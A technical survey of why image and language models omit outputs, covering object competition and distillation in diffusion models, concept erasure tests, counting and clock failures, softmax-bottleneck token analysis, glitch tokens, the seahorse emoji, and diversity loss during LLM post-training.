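| Two | 81% | 92% |
| Four | 44% | 64% |
| Six | 18% | 40% |

The first column also shows that the objects compete. Two objects both appeared 81% of the time, as they would if each had an independent 90% chance of appearing. With the same independent chances, all six would appear 53% of the time, but they did so only 18% of the time.

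### The first denoising steps

At any step, the network's current estimate of the noise implies a finished picture. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, used this to see what a model is heading for. If x_t is the noisy picture at step t, ε the predicted noise and ᾱ_t the share of the original signal that remains at that step, the implied picture is

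x̃ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε) / √ᾱ_t.

When prompted for a dog and a cat on a sofa, SDXL produced a picture that seemed to contain only a dog. But the picture implied at an intermediate step included a cat's face. The word "cat" had evidently reached the denoiser, and later steps removed the face. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often objects disappear this way.

Baek and colleagues made a similar comparison on many pictures from FLUX.1-dev. In the early steps, the implied picture matched the finished one on whether a requested object was present only 41% of the time, mostly because the object had not yet formed. By the intermediate steps, the two matched 96.5% of the time, so few objects appeared or disappeared after that.

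Such pictures show when it becomes visible whether an object will appear, but not which steps decide this. To identify those steps, researchers replace some steps and leave the others unchanged, as Gandikota and Bau did to study distillation.

### Variety lost in distillation

Distilled models often produce similar pictures from different starting noises. Gandikota and Bau asked whether the missing variety was entirely gone from the network. They compared SDXL with four distilled versions: Turbo, Lightning, LCM and DMD2.

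First they checked whether the concepts had survived distillation. They trained controls on SDXL, which are small sets of extra weights that each change one attribute, such as a person's age, or add an art style or a particular subject. They then inserted these controls into the distilled models without further training. The age control still worked, which suggests that distillation had not reorganised how the network represents age. It changed how well the pictures matched the attribute by 17.8% to 27.1% in the distilled models, compared with 20.4% in SDXL. For a watercolour style, the change was 27.5% to 39.2%, compared with 34.3%. Controls trained on distilled models also worked in SDXL, although training them on LCM was difficult.

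These tests cover a handful of common attributes and styles, so rarer concepts might not have survived as well. For the concepts tested, the loss of variety must have another cause. The implied pictures suggested it was the first step, where the distilled models fixed most of the composition, while SDXL took about 30% of its steps to do so. Gandikota and Bau therefore ran the first step with SDXL and the rest with a distilled model. They measured variety as the average visual distance between pictures for the same prompt, using 100 pictures for each of five prompts.

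| Method | Variety | FID (lower is better) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, 50 steps | 0.337 | 12.74 | 9.22 |
| Distilled model, 4 steps | 0.264 | 15.52 | 0.64 |
| SDXL for the first step, distilled model for the rest | 0.350 | 10.79 | 0.64 |

So the distilled model's later steps can produce varied pictures if the first step's output is varied. Skipping the distilled first step also restored much of the variety, though the pictures matched their prompts less well than the hybrid's. This suggests that the distilled first step removes variety that the random noise would otherwise provide.

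The hybrid's lead over SDXL itself is less certain. The hybrid's output was more varied than SDXL's on three of the five prompts and less varied on the other two. Variety was highest when SDXL took its step with guidance near zero. Wang and colleagues found that strong guidance can narrow a model's output, so weaker guidance may explain part of the gain.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, repeated the swap on SD3-Medium and a four-step student, using the same prompts and starting noises for both. Replacing the student's first step raised variety from 0.214 to 0.312, above the teacher's 0.269, and variety rose for 98 of 100 prompts. The first step accounted for 91% of the gain from replacing steps.

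The variety gained by using the teacher for a step probably doesn't come from the teacher, because a smaller repair also increases variety. Tang and colleagues froze the student and added 72,192 constants, about 0.004% of the network's size, that act only in its first step. The constants are the same for every prompt and every starting noise, so they can hardly store the missing pictures. Variety rose to 0.294, while two automatic estimates of human preference fell by 0.7% and 1.5%. The student must already have had most of what it needed to produce varied pictures.

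New poses and backgrounds could raise these variety scores even if the images still lacked a whole kind of content, such as people in front of churches.

### Erased concepts

Developers sometimes train a model to stop drawing something, such as a living artist's style. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can work. In avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the network towards the concept, but the network can still draw it. In removal, the network itself becomes unlikely to draw the concept, however someone steers it.

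Researchers used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, all seven seemed to work: a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4% of pictures. The methods differed more on harder tests. In one, the concept reappeared in 71% of pictures after a method that edits the link between words and picture, but in fewer than 1% after one that trains the network directly to make the concept less likely.

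The more thorough method also did more damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised them in 52% of that method's pictures, compared with 75% for the method that edits the link. Several methods passed one test and failed another, so when a concept doesn't reappear on a single test, that is weak evidence that it is gone.

The pictures that replace an erased concept also give some evidence of how it was erased. Methods closer to removal tended to produce the same substitute repeatedly, while those closer to avoidance produced more varied pictures. The pattern isn't reliable, since avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute.

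### Tracing a wrong count

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested most of these stages in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using requests for a stated number of objects. When they asked for 12 to 30 objects, people counted the exact number in only 4% of the pictures.

**Text encoder.** Yue and Vance could read the large numbers from the encoder's output in the right order, so the encoder had kept at least the information about which number was larger.

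Researchers changed the number in the prompt during a short window of denoising steps and left it unchanged in the others. The number had its effect in the first steps, so it did reach the denoiser.

In the next test, the starting noise stayed fixed and only the requested number changed. For requests of two to eight, the larger request produced more objects in 80% of the pairs whose counts differed. For requests of 12 to 25, it did so in 57%, close to chance. Among these large requests, changing the number changed the count by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly more than the factor of about 1.6 from changing the noise or from writing "12" instead of "twelve".

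The layout, by contrast, depended mainly on the noise. When the noise stayed the same and the requested number changed, the pattern of light and dark areas had a correlation of 0.70 with the original, compared with 0.10 for new noise. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) had also concluded that the noise, not the requested count, determines the layout. Yue and Vance's results agree on this but show that the noise's coarse structure does not fix the count, since redrawing only the noise's fine detail changed the count about two-thirds as much as requesting a new number did.

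In the final test, the model started from a noisy grid that already contained the right number of objects. It then drew exactly that number in 59% of pictures, so it can often draw a crowd of the right size when given the arrangement.

Together these tests place the fault in the denoiser's first steps, which receive the number but don't turn it into a layout with that many positions for objects. Training data may still be the underlying cause. Fine-tuning on crowds with known counts did not make the model generate the requested number of objects when that number was large, but a short fine-tuning run may be too weak to undo the effects of the original training.

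FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image follow large numbers loosely, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium barely follows them at all. The first two drew the exact number requested in only 13% and 21% of pictures, respectively, but the larger request produced more objects in 73% and 78% of pairs. A score that counts only exact matches can miss the difference between loosely following a request and barely following it. In a simulation, an estimator that followed the request loosely matched it exactly only 5% to 7% of the time.

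### Familiar failures in late 2026

Counting remains difficult for commercial systems too. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems, two open models and two specialised counting methods. Accuracy fell sharply as the requested number rose, and all nine were weak above 50 objects. Wadhwa and colleagues model the objects as competing for a limited number of distinguishable regions. If n objects fall at random into R regions, about n²/(2R) pairs land in the same region, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number of overlapping pairs.

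Text-to-image models are also known for failing to draw a completely full wine glass, but the evidence on this is older. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) reports that commercial models failed on some prompts about the state of an object, a category that includes full containers, and recommends better training and rewritten captions. Image models have changed too much since then for those results to show how current models perform.

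The evidence on clocks is much better. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 20 current models on 7 October 2026. Each picture had to contain three clocks, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed about 10:10 in 69% of pictures. Watch advertisements often show that time, which may explain the result, though the study did not test this.

With the times in digits, all three clocks were right in 34% of pictures. Describing the position of each hand in words did no better, at 30%. Adding a simple drawing of the three dials to that description raised the figure to 75%. The models differed greatly, as these results out of nine pictures each show:

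| Model | Times in digits | Hands described in words | Words plus drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.3 Image | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Krea 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 when given only text but got every clock right when given the drawing, so it can draw the requested times. Part of the improvement may come from the drawing's plain style, which some models copied and which may make a dial easier to draw or read. Krea 2 failed even with the drawing, so it may be unable to draw these times or may just be poor at using a reference picture.

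In an earlier trial, Seedream 4 4K printed the three requested times in the watches' date windows but left all the hands at 10:10. The requested times clearly reached the image without affecting the hands, much as the number in the counting failure reached the denoiser without affecting the arrangement. Cazzaniga used commercial platforms, which do not let users replace an encoder layer or a denoising step and may process a prompt before the model receives it. Finding the exact stage at which a requested time stops affecting the hands would require repeating the test on open models.

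## Checking whether a language model's output layer can produce a word

A language model's final step is much simpler than an image generator's. After its layers have processed the text so far, the model has a final state h, which is a list of d numbers, and a single matrix turns h into one score per token. Anyone with the weights can calculate which outputs this step allows, and for some questions the result is a proof.

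The matrix, or output layer, has one row of d numbers for each token. The score of token i is

s_i = w_i · h + b_i,

where w_i is the token's row and b_i is a constant called the bias, which many models leave out. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j).

Because e^(s_i) is never zero, software that samples from these probabilities could draw any token in any context. Some software instead uses greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score, so a token that can never score highest will never appear. Whether a model can produce a token therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the weights.

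### The softmax bottleneck

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the state. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives an example from translation models, with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and a state of 1,024 numbers.

A model's scores can be arranged in a table with one row per context and one column per token. Without the bias, every row combines the same d patterns in amounts set by the state's d numbers, so the table is a matrix of rank at most d. If the true log-probabilities vary between contexts in many more than d independent ways, no choice of weights can reproduce them all. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

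The bottleneck also restricts how a model can rank tokens. With a state of two numbers and no bias, a model can rank three tokens in all six orders, but it can rank four tokens in only 12 of the 24. If the missing orders include every one that puts a particular token first, that token can never be the model's top choice.

For example, take the tokens "cat", "dog", "cow" and "yak", with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). For a state (x, y), their scores are x, y, −x − y and 0:

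| State | cat | dog | cow | yak | Probability of "yak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 15% |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 10% |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 11% |

The first three scores always sum to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more, and "yak" never scores strictly highest. Its probability is

1 / (1 + e^x + e^y + e^(−x−y)).

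The three exponentials multiply to 1, so their sum is at least 3 and the probability of "yak" is at most one quarter. Sampling would still produce "yak" often, but greedy decoding would never produce it, except perhaps at (0, 0), where all four words tie.

"Yak" can't rank first because, when the tokens are plotted on a graph, its point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Without a bias, a token inside the shape formed by the others can never rank first. If "yak" had a bias of 1, it would win whenever x and y were both below 1 and x + y was above −1. A third number in the state would also help, since "yak" could then have the row (0, 0, 1) and win at the state (0, 0, 1).

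### Testing real models

Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test for such tokens. For token t to rank first, there must be a state h that satisfies

(w_i − w_t) · h + (b_i − b_t) < 0

for every other token i. Each inequality rules out half of the space of possible states. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, determines whether any state satisfies them all. If none does, the token can never rank first. Layer inversion, the image counterpart, gives no such proof, because a failed search may only have got stuck.

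The exact test is slow for large vocabularies, so the researchers tried a quick search first. For each token, the search started with the state h equal to the token's own row. If another token scored higher, the search reflected h across the boundary where the two tokens tie and checked again, for up to 2,500 steps. If it found a state where the original token scored highest, that proved the output layer could produce the token. The researchers ran the exact test only on the remaining tokens, assuming that each number in the state lies between −100 and 100.

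Grivas and colleagues tested 150 public models. In all seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, every token could rank first. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never rank first, and all 13 came from one family of 32 models with 512 numbers in the state. The paper gives the total of such tokens as both 427 and 476. Of these, 307 were single characters and most of the rest were noise. Only two were word stems, "erecti" in English and the Russian for "preliminary" without its ending.

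Even those two stems did not make any word impossible to write. "Erecti" came from unusual splits of rare or misspelled words in clinical text, and the models could write the same words with other tokens. A missing token is weaker evidence than a missing object in a picture, because a model can often spell the word from smaller pieces.

Passing the test also proves less than failing it. The test finds a state that puts the token first, but the earlier layers may never produce that state from any text. Grivas and colleagues suspect that some tokens that pass are still hard to produce, because a state that is hard for a search algorithm to find may also be hard to reach through training.

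The tested models are now old, and both states and vocabularies have grown since. The geometry gives little reason to expect many tokens that the output layer cannot produce in larger models. In simulations with 10,000 random rows, the researchers expected none once the state had more than about 30 numbers. But trained rows are not random, so the only way to find out whether a current model has any such tokens is to run the test on it.

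### The output layer during training

A language model with a small state may still be able to rank any token first. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a state of two numbers is enough, in principle, to give the most likely next token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. Suppose the tokens' rows all have length 1 and are spaced evenly around a circle. A state that points in the same direction as one token's row gives that token the highest score, because every other row points in a different direction. But with 50,000 tokens, its lead over the next-highest score is only about eight billionths of the state's length, so that length would have to be enormous to make the token likely.

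Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck matters more for learning. After each training example, the loss gives a correction for every token's score, g = p − y, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token, and y is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others. The earlier layers receive only the d numbers in Wᵀg, where W is the output matrix.

In the four-token example, every token has a probability of 1/4 at the state (0, 0). If the next word is "cat", then g is (−3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and Wᵀg is (−1, 0), so training moves the state towards the row for "cat". If the next word is "yak", then g is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, −3/4) and Wᵀg is (0, 0), so the earlier layers receive no signal, even though the model gave "yak" a probability of only 1/4.

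Godey and Artzi measured this loss in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, and found that the part of the correction lost at the output layer was 95% to 99% as long as the full correction. The surviving part is still 14% to 31% as long as the original, rather than 1% to 5%, because the two parts are at right angles and their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. This fits the cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that they measured between the surviving part and the full correction.

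To see how much the bottleneck slows training, researchers trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each. All had the same layers before the output, but the maximum rank of the output matrix ranged from 32 to 4,096. The rank-32 model needed about 16 times as much text as the rank-4,096 model to reach the same loss (11 billion tokens versus 700 million). But a lower rank also restricts which distributions a model can express, so this experiment alone doesn't show that lost gradients caused the delay.

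Their second experiment used an artificial language, SpamLang, in which each sequence is one symbol repeated. Even a very small state can express this language. A model with 576 numbers in its state learned it easily with a small vocabulary but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate they tried. The training text stayed at 41 million tokens, though, so the average symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times with the largest. Keeping the number of appearances per symbol constant would separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of fewer examples.

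Both experiments make it plausible that training at the output layer contributes to omissions. But they measured only how well models learn overall, so they don't link any particular missing word to that training.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often from different text. Some tokens therefore almost never occur in the model's training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. People call these glitch tokens because putting one in a prompt can cause garbled or unrelated answers.

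Many under-trained tokens are leftovers from the way tokenizers work. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges common neighbours into longer tokens, but keeps the shorter ones. GPT-2's vocabulary includes both " TheNitromeFan" and the fragment " TheNitrome". When the full name appears in text, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the fragment hardly ever occurs. Which other tokens are under-trained depends on the training data. *From Where Words Come* (2026) analysed three coding models and found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, while most of those in CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder were non-Latin words or characters.

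Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find these tokens from the weights, without access to the training data. They used two signs:

- **Small input rows.** Many models have a separate matrix that turns each input token into numbers. A token's row in this matrix changes only when the token appears in the text, apart from weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights. The row of an unseen token therefore keeps its small starting size or shrinks towards zero.
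- **Similar output rows.** Every training step changes all the rows of the output layer. The gradient for row i is (p_i − y_i)h, and for a token that never comes next, y_i is always 0. Each step therefore pushes its row away from the current state. Tokens that never come next all drift in a similar direction, so their rows resemble those of tokens known to be unused.

Only the second sign works for models that use the same matrix for input and output. Whether or not the matrix is shared, the weights can only be used to find candidates. Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and gave the model prompts designed to make it repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. These confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

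They checked this shortcut on OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the top 2% had already found 175 of them. Both signs also correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in training.

Models that share a tokenizer can have very different numbers of under-trained tokens, depending on their training data. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer and had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo used that tokenizer with different training data and had 178. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both have it in their vocabularies.

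The signs still work on recent models. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, studied the tokens for single bytes, which let a model write any character that has no token of its own. In Qwen3.8-27B, unused padding rows had a length of about 0.23, compared with a median of 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In this model and three others, 13 byte tokens were still at their starting values. These 13 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, so their absence from a model's output is not a failure.

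Three other byte tokens never appeared in the 540 megabytes of public text that Zhang and colleagues collected, yet their rows in the models were as long as those of common tokens. The weights can thus reveal training that a sample of text would miss. Row length gives at best a rough estimate of how much training a token received, because it rises with frequency only up to a point that differs between models.

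A model can understand a word even when the word's token is under-trained. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GlitchPatch*. When asked about the glitch token "fortawesome", a model described a game about building forts. When asked about "fort awesome", which the tokenizer splits into ordinary tokens, the model correctly described a library of icons. The researchers then replaced glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the models' weights. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens across ten models, so in those cases the models could already handle the text and had failed only because of how it was tokenized.

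They cite reports that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 still have glitch tokens. Their counts are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, at 12% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B and 17% in Llama 3.1 8B. But they count a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its letters, and a model can miscount the letters of a word it has seen millions of times.

### The seahorse emoji

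Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse, and its maintainers rejected a proposal for one in 2018. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) reports that on 6 September 2025 an X user posted ChatGPT's confused answer to a question about the emoji. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5 wrote that it had found the emoji, produced horses, unicorns and sea animals, and repeatedly contradicted itself.

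Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, tried GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then investigated the seahorse emoji problem on the blog vgel.me. According to Vogel, the model's middle layers build a state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". The same process for a horse leads to the horse emoji, but no seahorse emoji exists, so the output layer gives the highest score to something similar. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes a version of this account, which it credits to Brian Huang, in which the closest match is a fish.

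Many emoji have no token of their own, and the model writes them as several byte tokens in a row. Saying that the model can't produce a seahorse emoji because it lacks the token is therefore a simplification. The output layer could produce any valid sequence of bytes, but no sequence encodes a seahorse emoji.

The model's omission is therefore the correct answer, "no", rather than the emoji. The output layer can easily produce that answer, which consists of ordinary tokens. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons from Vogel for the wrong answer. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the training data may contain their claims. Or the model may generalise from the many other sea animals that do have emoji, as people might. Whether a model that answers "yes" also has the correct answer stored somewhere is a separate question.

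Once the model has written the fish, the fish becomes part of the text that the model processes at the next step. Because the fish doesn't match the promised seahorse, a correction is a likely continuation, followed by another attempt that fails in the same way. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a different guess from van der Meulen about why the fish appears, which is that the model splits the word into "sea" and "horse", and "sea" leads it to marine emoji. Van der Meulen also attributes the loop to the many passages in the training data where someone makes a statement and then corrects it.

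### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

Vogel's evidence for the "seahorse plus emoji" state came from the logit lens. This technique takes the state after an intermediate layer and sends it directly to the output layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. If h_l is the state after layer l, the lens computes

softmax(W × norm(h_l)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation step. The result is a list of the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Diffusion Lens, which draws pictures from the earlier layers of a text encoder, works in much the same way.

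However, the output layer was trained only on final states, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently. Suppose a middle layer in the four-token example produces the state (3, 0), and the next layer swaps the two numbers. At the middle layer, the lens would give "cat" a probability of 91%, but the model's final output would give 91% to "dog". The blog post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the lens, says that the lens shows some of what is going on, "not all of it".

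The lens is also limited in the seahorse case because it shows a state only as a list of tokens, and no token means "seahorse emoji". Researchers therefore have to infer the combined idea from tokens related to seahorses and tokens related to emoji. Those tokens could also appear if the model represented the topic of the question and the expectation of some emoji separately.

An intervention would be stronger evidence. Researchers could take animal emoji that have a single token and measure how each emoji's row differs from the row for the animal's name. They could then add the average difference to the row for "seahorse", or to an average of the rows for its pieces, and insert the result into the output layer as the row for a new token. If that token ranked first wherever the seahorse emoji belonged in the output, and stayed low when the prompt asked for a fish, the state would contain the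 combination that Vogel describes. Until someone runs such a test, the account of the middle layers is a plausible interpretation of the lens results, and the explanations for the "yes" and the loop remain conjecture.

### Whether models still fail

Some models answered correctly even in 2025. An early release of SeahorseBench listed three models, including Kimi K2 0905 and Qwen3 Max, all with perfect scores. Gemini and Meta AI also answered correctly when heise tried them, but both answers mentioned the public discussion of the question. A correct answer may therefore show only that a model has processed text about the seahorse emoji. A better test would use other plausible but nonexistent emoji that nobody has written about.

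In *Is there a seahorse emoji*, by the company Opper, all six models on one panel answered "yes", although Claude Opus 4.5 gave a squid and then questioned its own answer. On another Opper panel, GPT-5 answered "yes" and invented a claim about when the emoji appeared, while o3 answered "no". In a later exchange on Opper, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered that no dedicated seahorse emoji exists. It is the newest model in these tests and is no longer current, so the tests don't show whether the models of late 2026 still fail.

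## Measuring the range of answers that post-training removes

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 15 language models each answered "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The output layer doesn't force this, since the same models occasionally compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Many researchers attribute the repetition to post-training, which turns a raw text predictor (the base model) into an assistant. Post-training usually has three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

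Researchers sample many answers to one prompt, measure how much they differ, and compare that variation with the variation in the base model's answers or in people's. The pixel counts that revealed the missing people in the churches have no direct equivalent here, because nobody can list every metaphor that a model ought to produce. Researchers also have to separate wording from meaning, because "Time is a river" and "the hours flow past like a stream" share almost no words but express the same idea.

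### Counting distinct answers

Counting distinct words and phrases is an easy way to measure variety of wording. To measure variety of meaning, researchers use an embedding model, a network that turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Treated as vectors, two lists have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

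*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a way to turn these similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. Put the similarities between all n answers in an n-by-n table, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_n. None is negative and they sum to 1, so they behave like probabilities.
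3. Take the exponential of their entropy: Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and n if they have nothing in common. If 16 answers form two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, two eigenvalues are ½, the rest are zero, and the score is 2.

Answers to the same prompt are always somewhat related, so the score isn't a simple count of different answers. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 count as only 1.5 answers. Sixteen answers in which every pair has a similarity of 0.88 score about 1.9, even though all 16 differ and they don't fall into two groups.

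The standard score also gives little weight to rare answers, which are the most likely to go missing. A set of 15 identical answers and one unrelated answer contains two distinct answers but scores only 1.26. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions with an adjustable order and recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. At order 0.1, the same set scores about 1.9.

### Choosing a fair comparison

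Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that language models give similar answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, using more than 70 models, and report 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, which share a developer, produced the same motto word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come from different developers but used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

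For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests, so they differ in both topic and format. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers grouped the ideas, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The models do converge, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

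Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had collected human answers to these prompts. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that matched human habits would often make the comparison too. The researchers tried to gather human answers to three prompts but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Surveys that predate chatbots avoid this problem. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used several long-running opinion surveys. They calculated the probability that two answers to the same question match, which is

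C = Σ p(a)²,

where p(a) is the share of answers that are a. Dividing the model's C by the human one gives a ratio above 1 if the model repeats itself more than people do. Three of the four small assistants they tested had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were *more* varied than human programmers. After enough fine-tuning on the human answers, the ratios moved close to 1 from both directions. Language models are therefore not bound to give a narrow range of answers, and how narrow they are depends on what they were trained to match.

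### Following one model through post-training

Comparing an assistant with its own base model shows more directly what post-training removed. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released a copy after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters. They belong to three lineages that start from the same base model:

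- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then went through preference training and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** started from the fine-tuned Think model. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** skipped the first two stages. It consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

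The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They removed any written-out reasoning first, so the results describe only the final answers. Their main measure of meaning was the average distance between answers, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

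| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 | skipped |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 | skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 | 93 |

The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it fell to 1.3.

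On story prompts, the Think model's stories became more similar in meaning but more varied in wording. Its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only wording would not have detected the narrowing in meaning.

The base model's lead is probably larger than measured, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words more than the 1.0 that the developers recommend for the base model.

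RL-Zero kept most of its variety but also improved much less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 56% for the base model. Another language model rated RL-Zero's stories better than the base model's only about half the time, but rated those of Think and Instruct better in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero may have stayed varied largely because its training changed the model less.

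### Why fine-tuning narrowed the answers

Fine-tuning on examples caused the largest loss of range in both lineages, even though it minimises the forward divergence, which penalises omissions heavily. This is probably because the target changed. The base model had learned to match trillions of tokens of varied text, and fine-tuning then taught Think to match the answers of two models. The fine-tuned model may have omitted very little of what was in those answers.

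The Instruct lineage supports this explanation. It started from a Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and fine-tuning on broader data recovered a median of 40% of what was lost, so the lineage's 38% loss is a net figure. However, the two lineages also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples include reasoning. Isolating the effect of the sources would require fine-tuning the same base model several times and changing only the number of teachers.

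Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found the same tendency in other models. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had a judge model label features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. The stories became more varied as base models got larger, but less varied as assistants did. In the researchers' training runs, the more closely a model fitted the fine-tuning data, the less varied its answers became, and adding examples made this worse. Larger models fit their data more closely, which would explain why they lose more variety.

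Language models often write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno linked this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right ones

Losing variety is good if the lost answers were wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. If the first figure drops and the second doesn't, post-training has only removed errors. The share of the drop that remained among correct answers varied widely:

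| Task | Drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The base model got about 8.5 of 16 GSM8K answers right, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7 effective answers. Think and Instruct got about 15 right, but their correct answers scored only 1.3 to 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. The Vendi score tends to rise with the number of answers, so the gap would probably be larger if the models were compared on equal numbers of correct answers.

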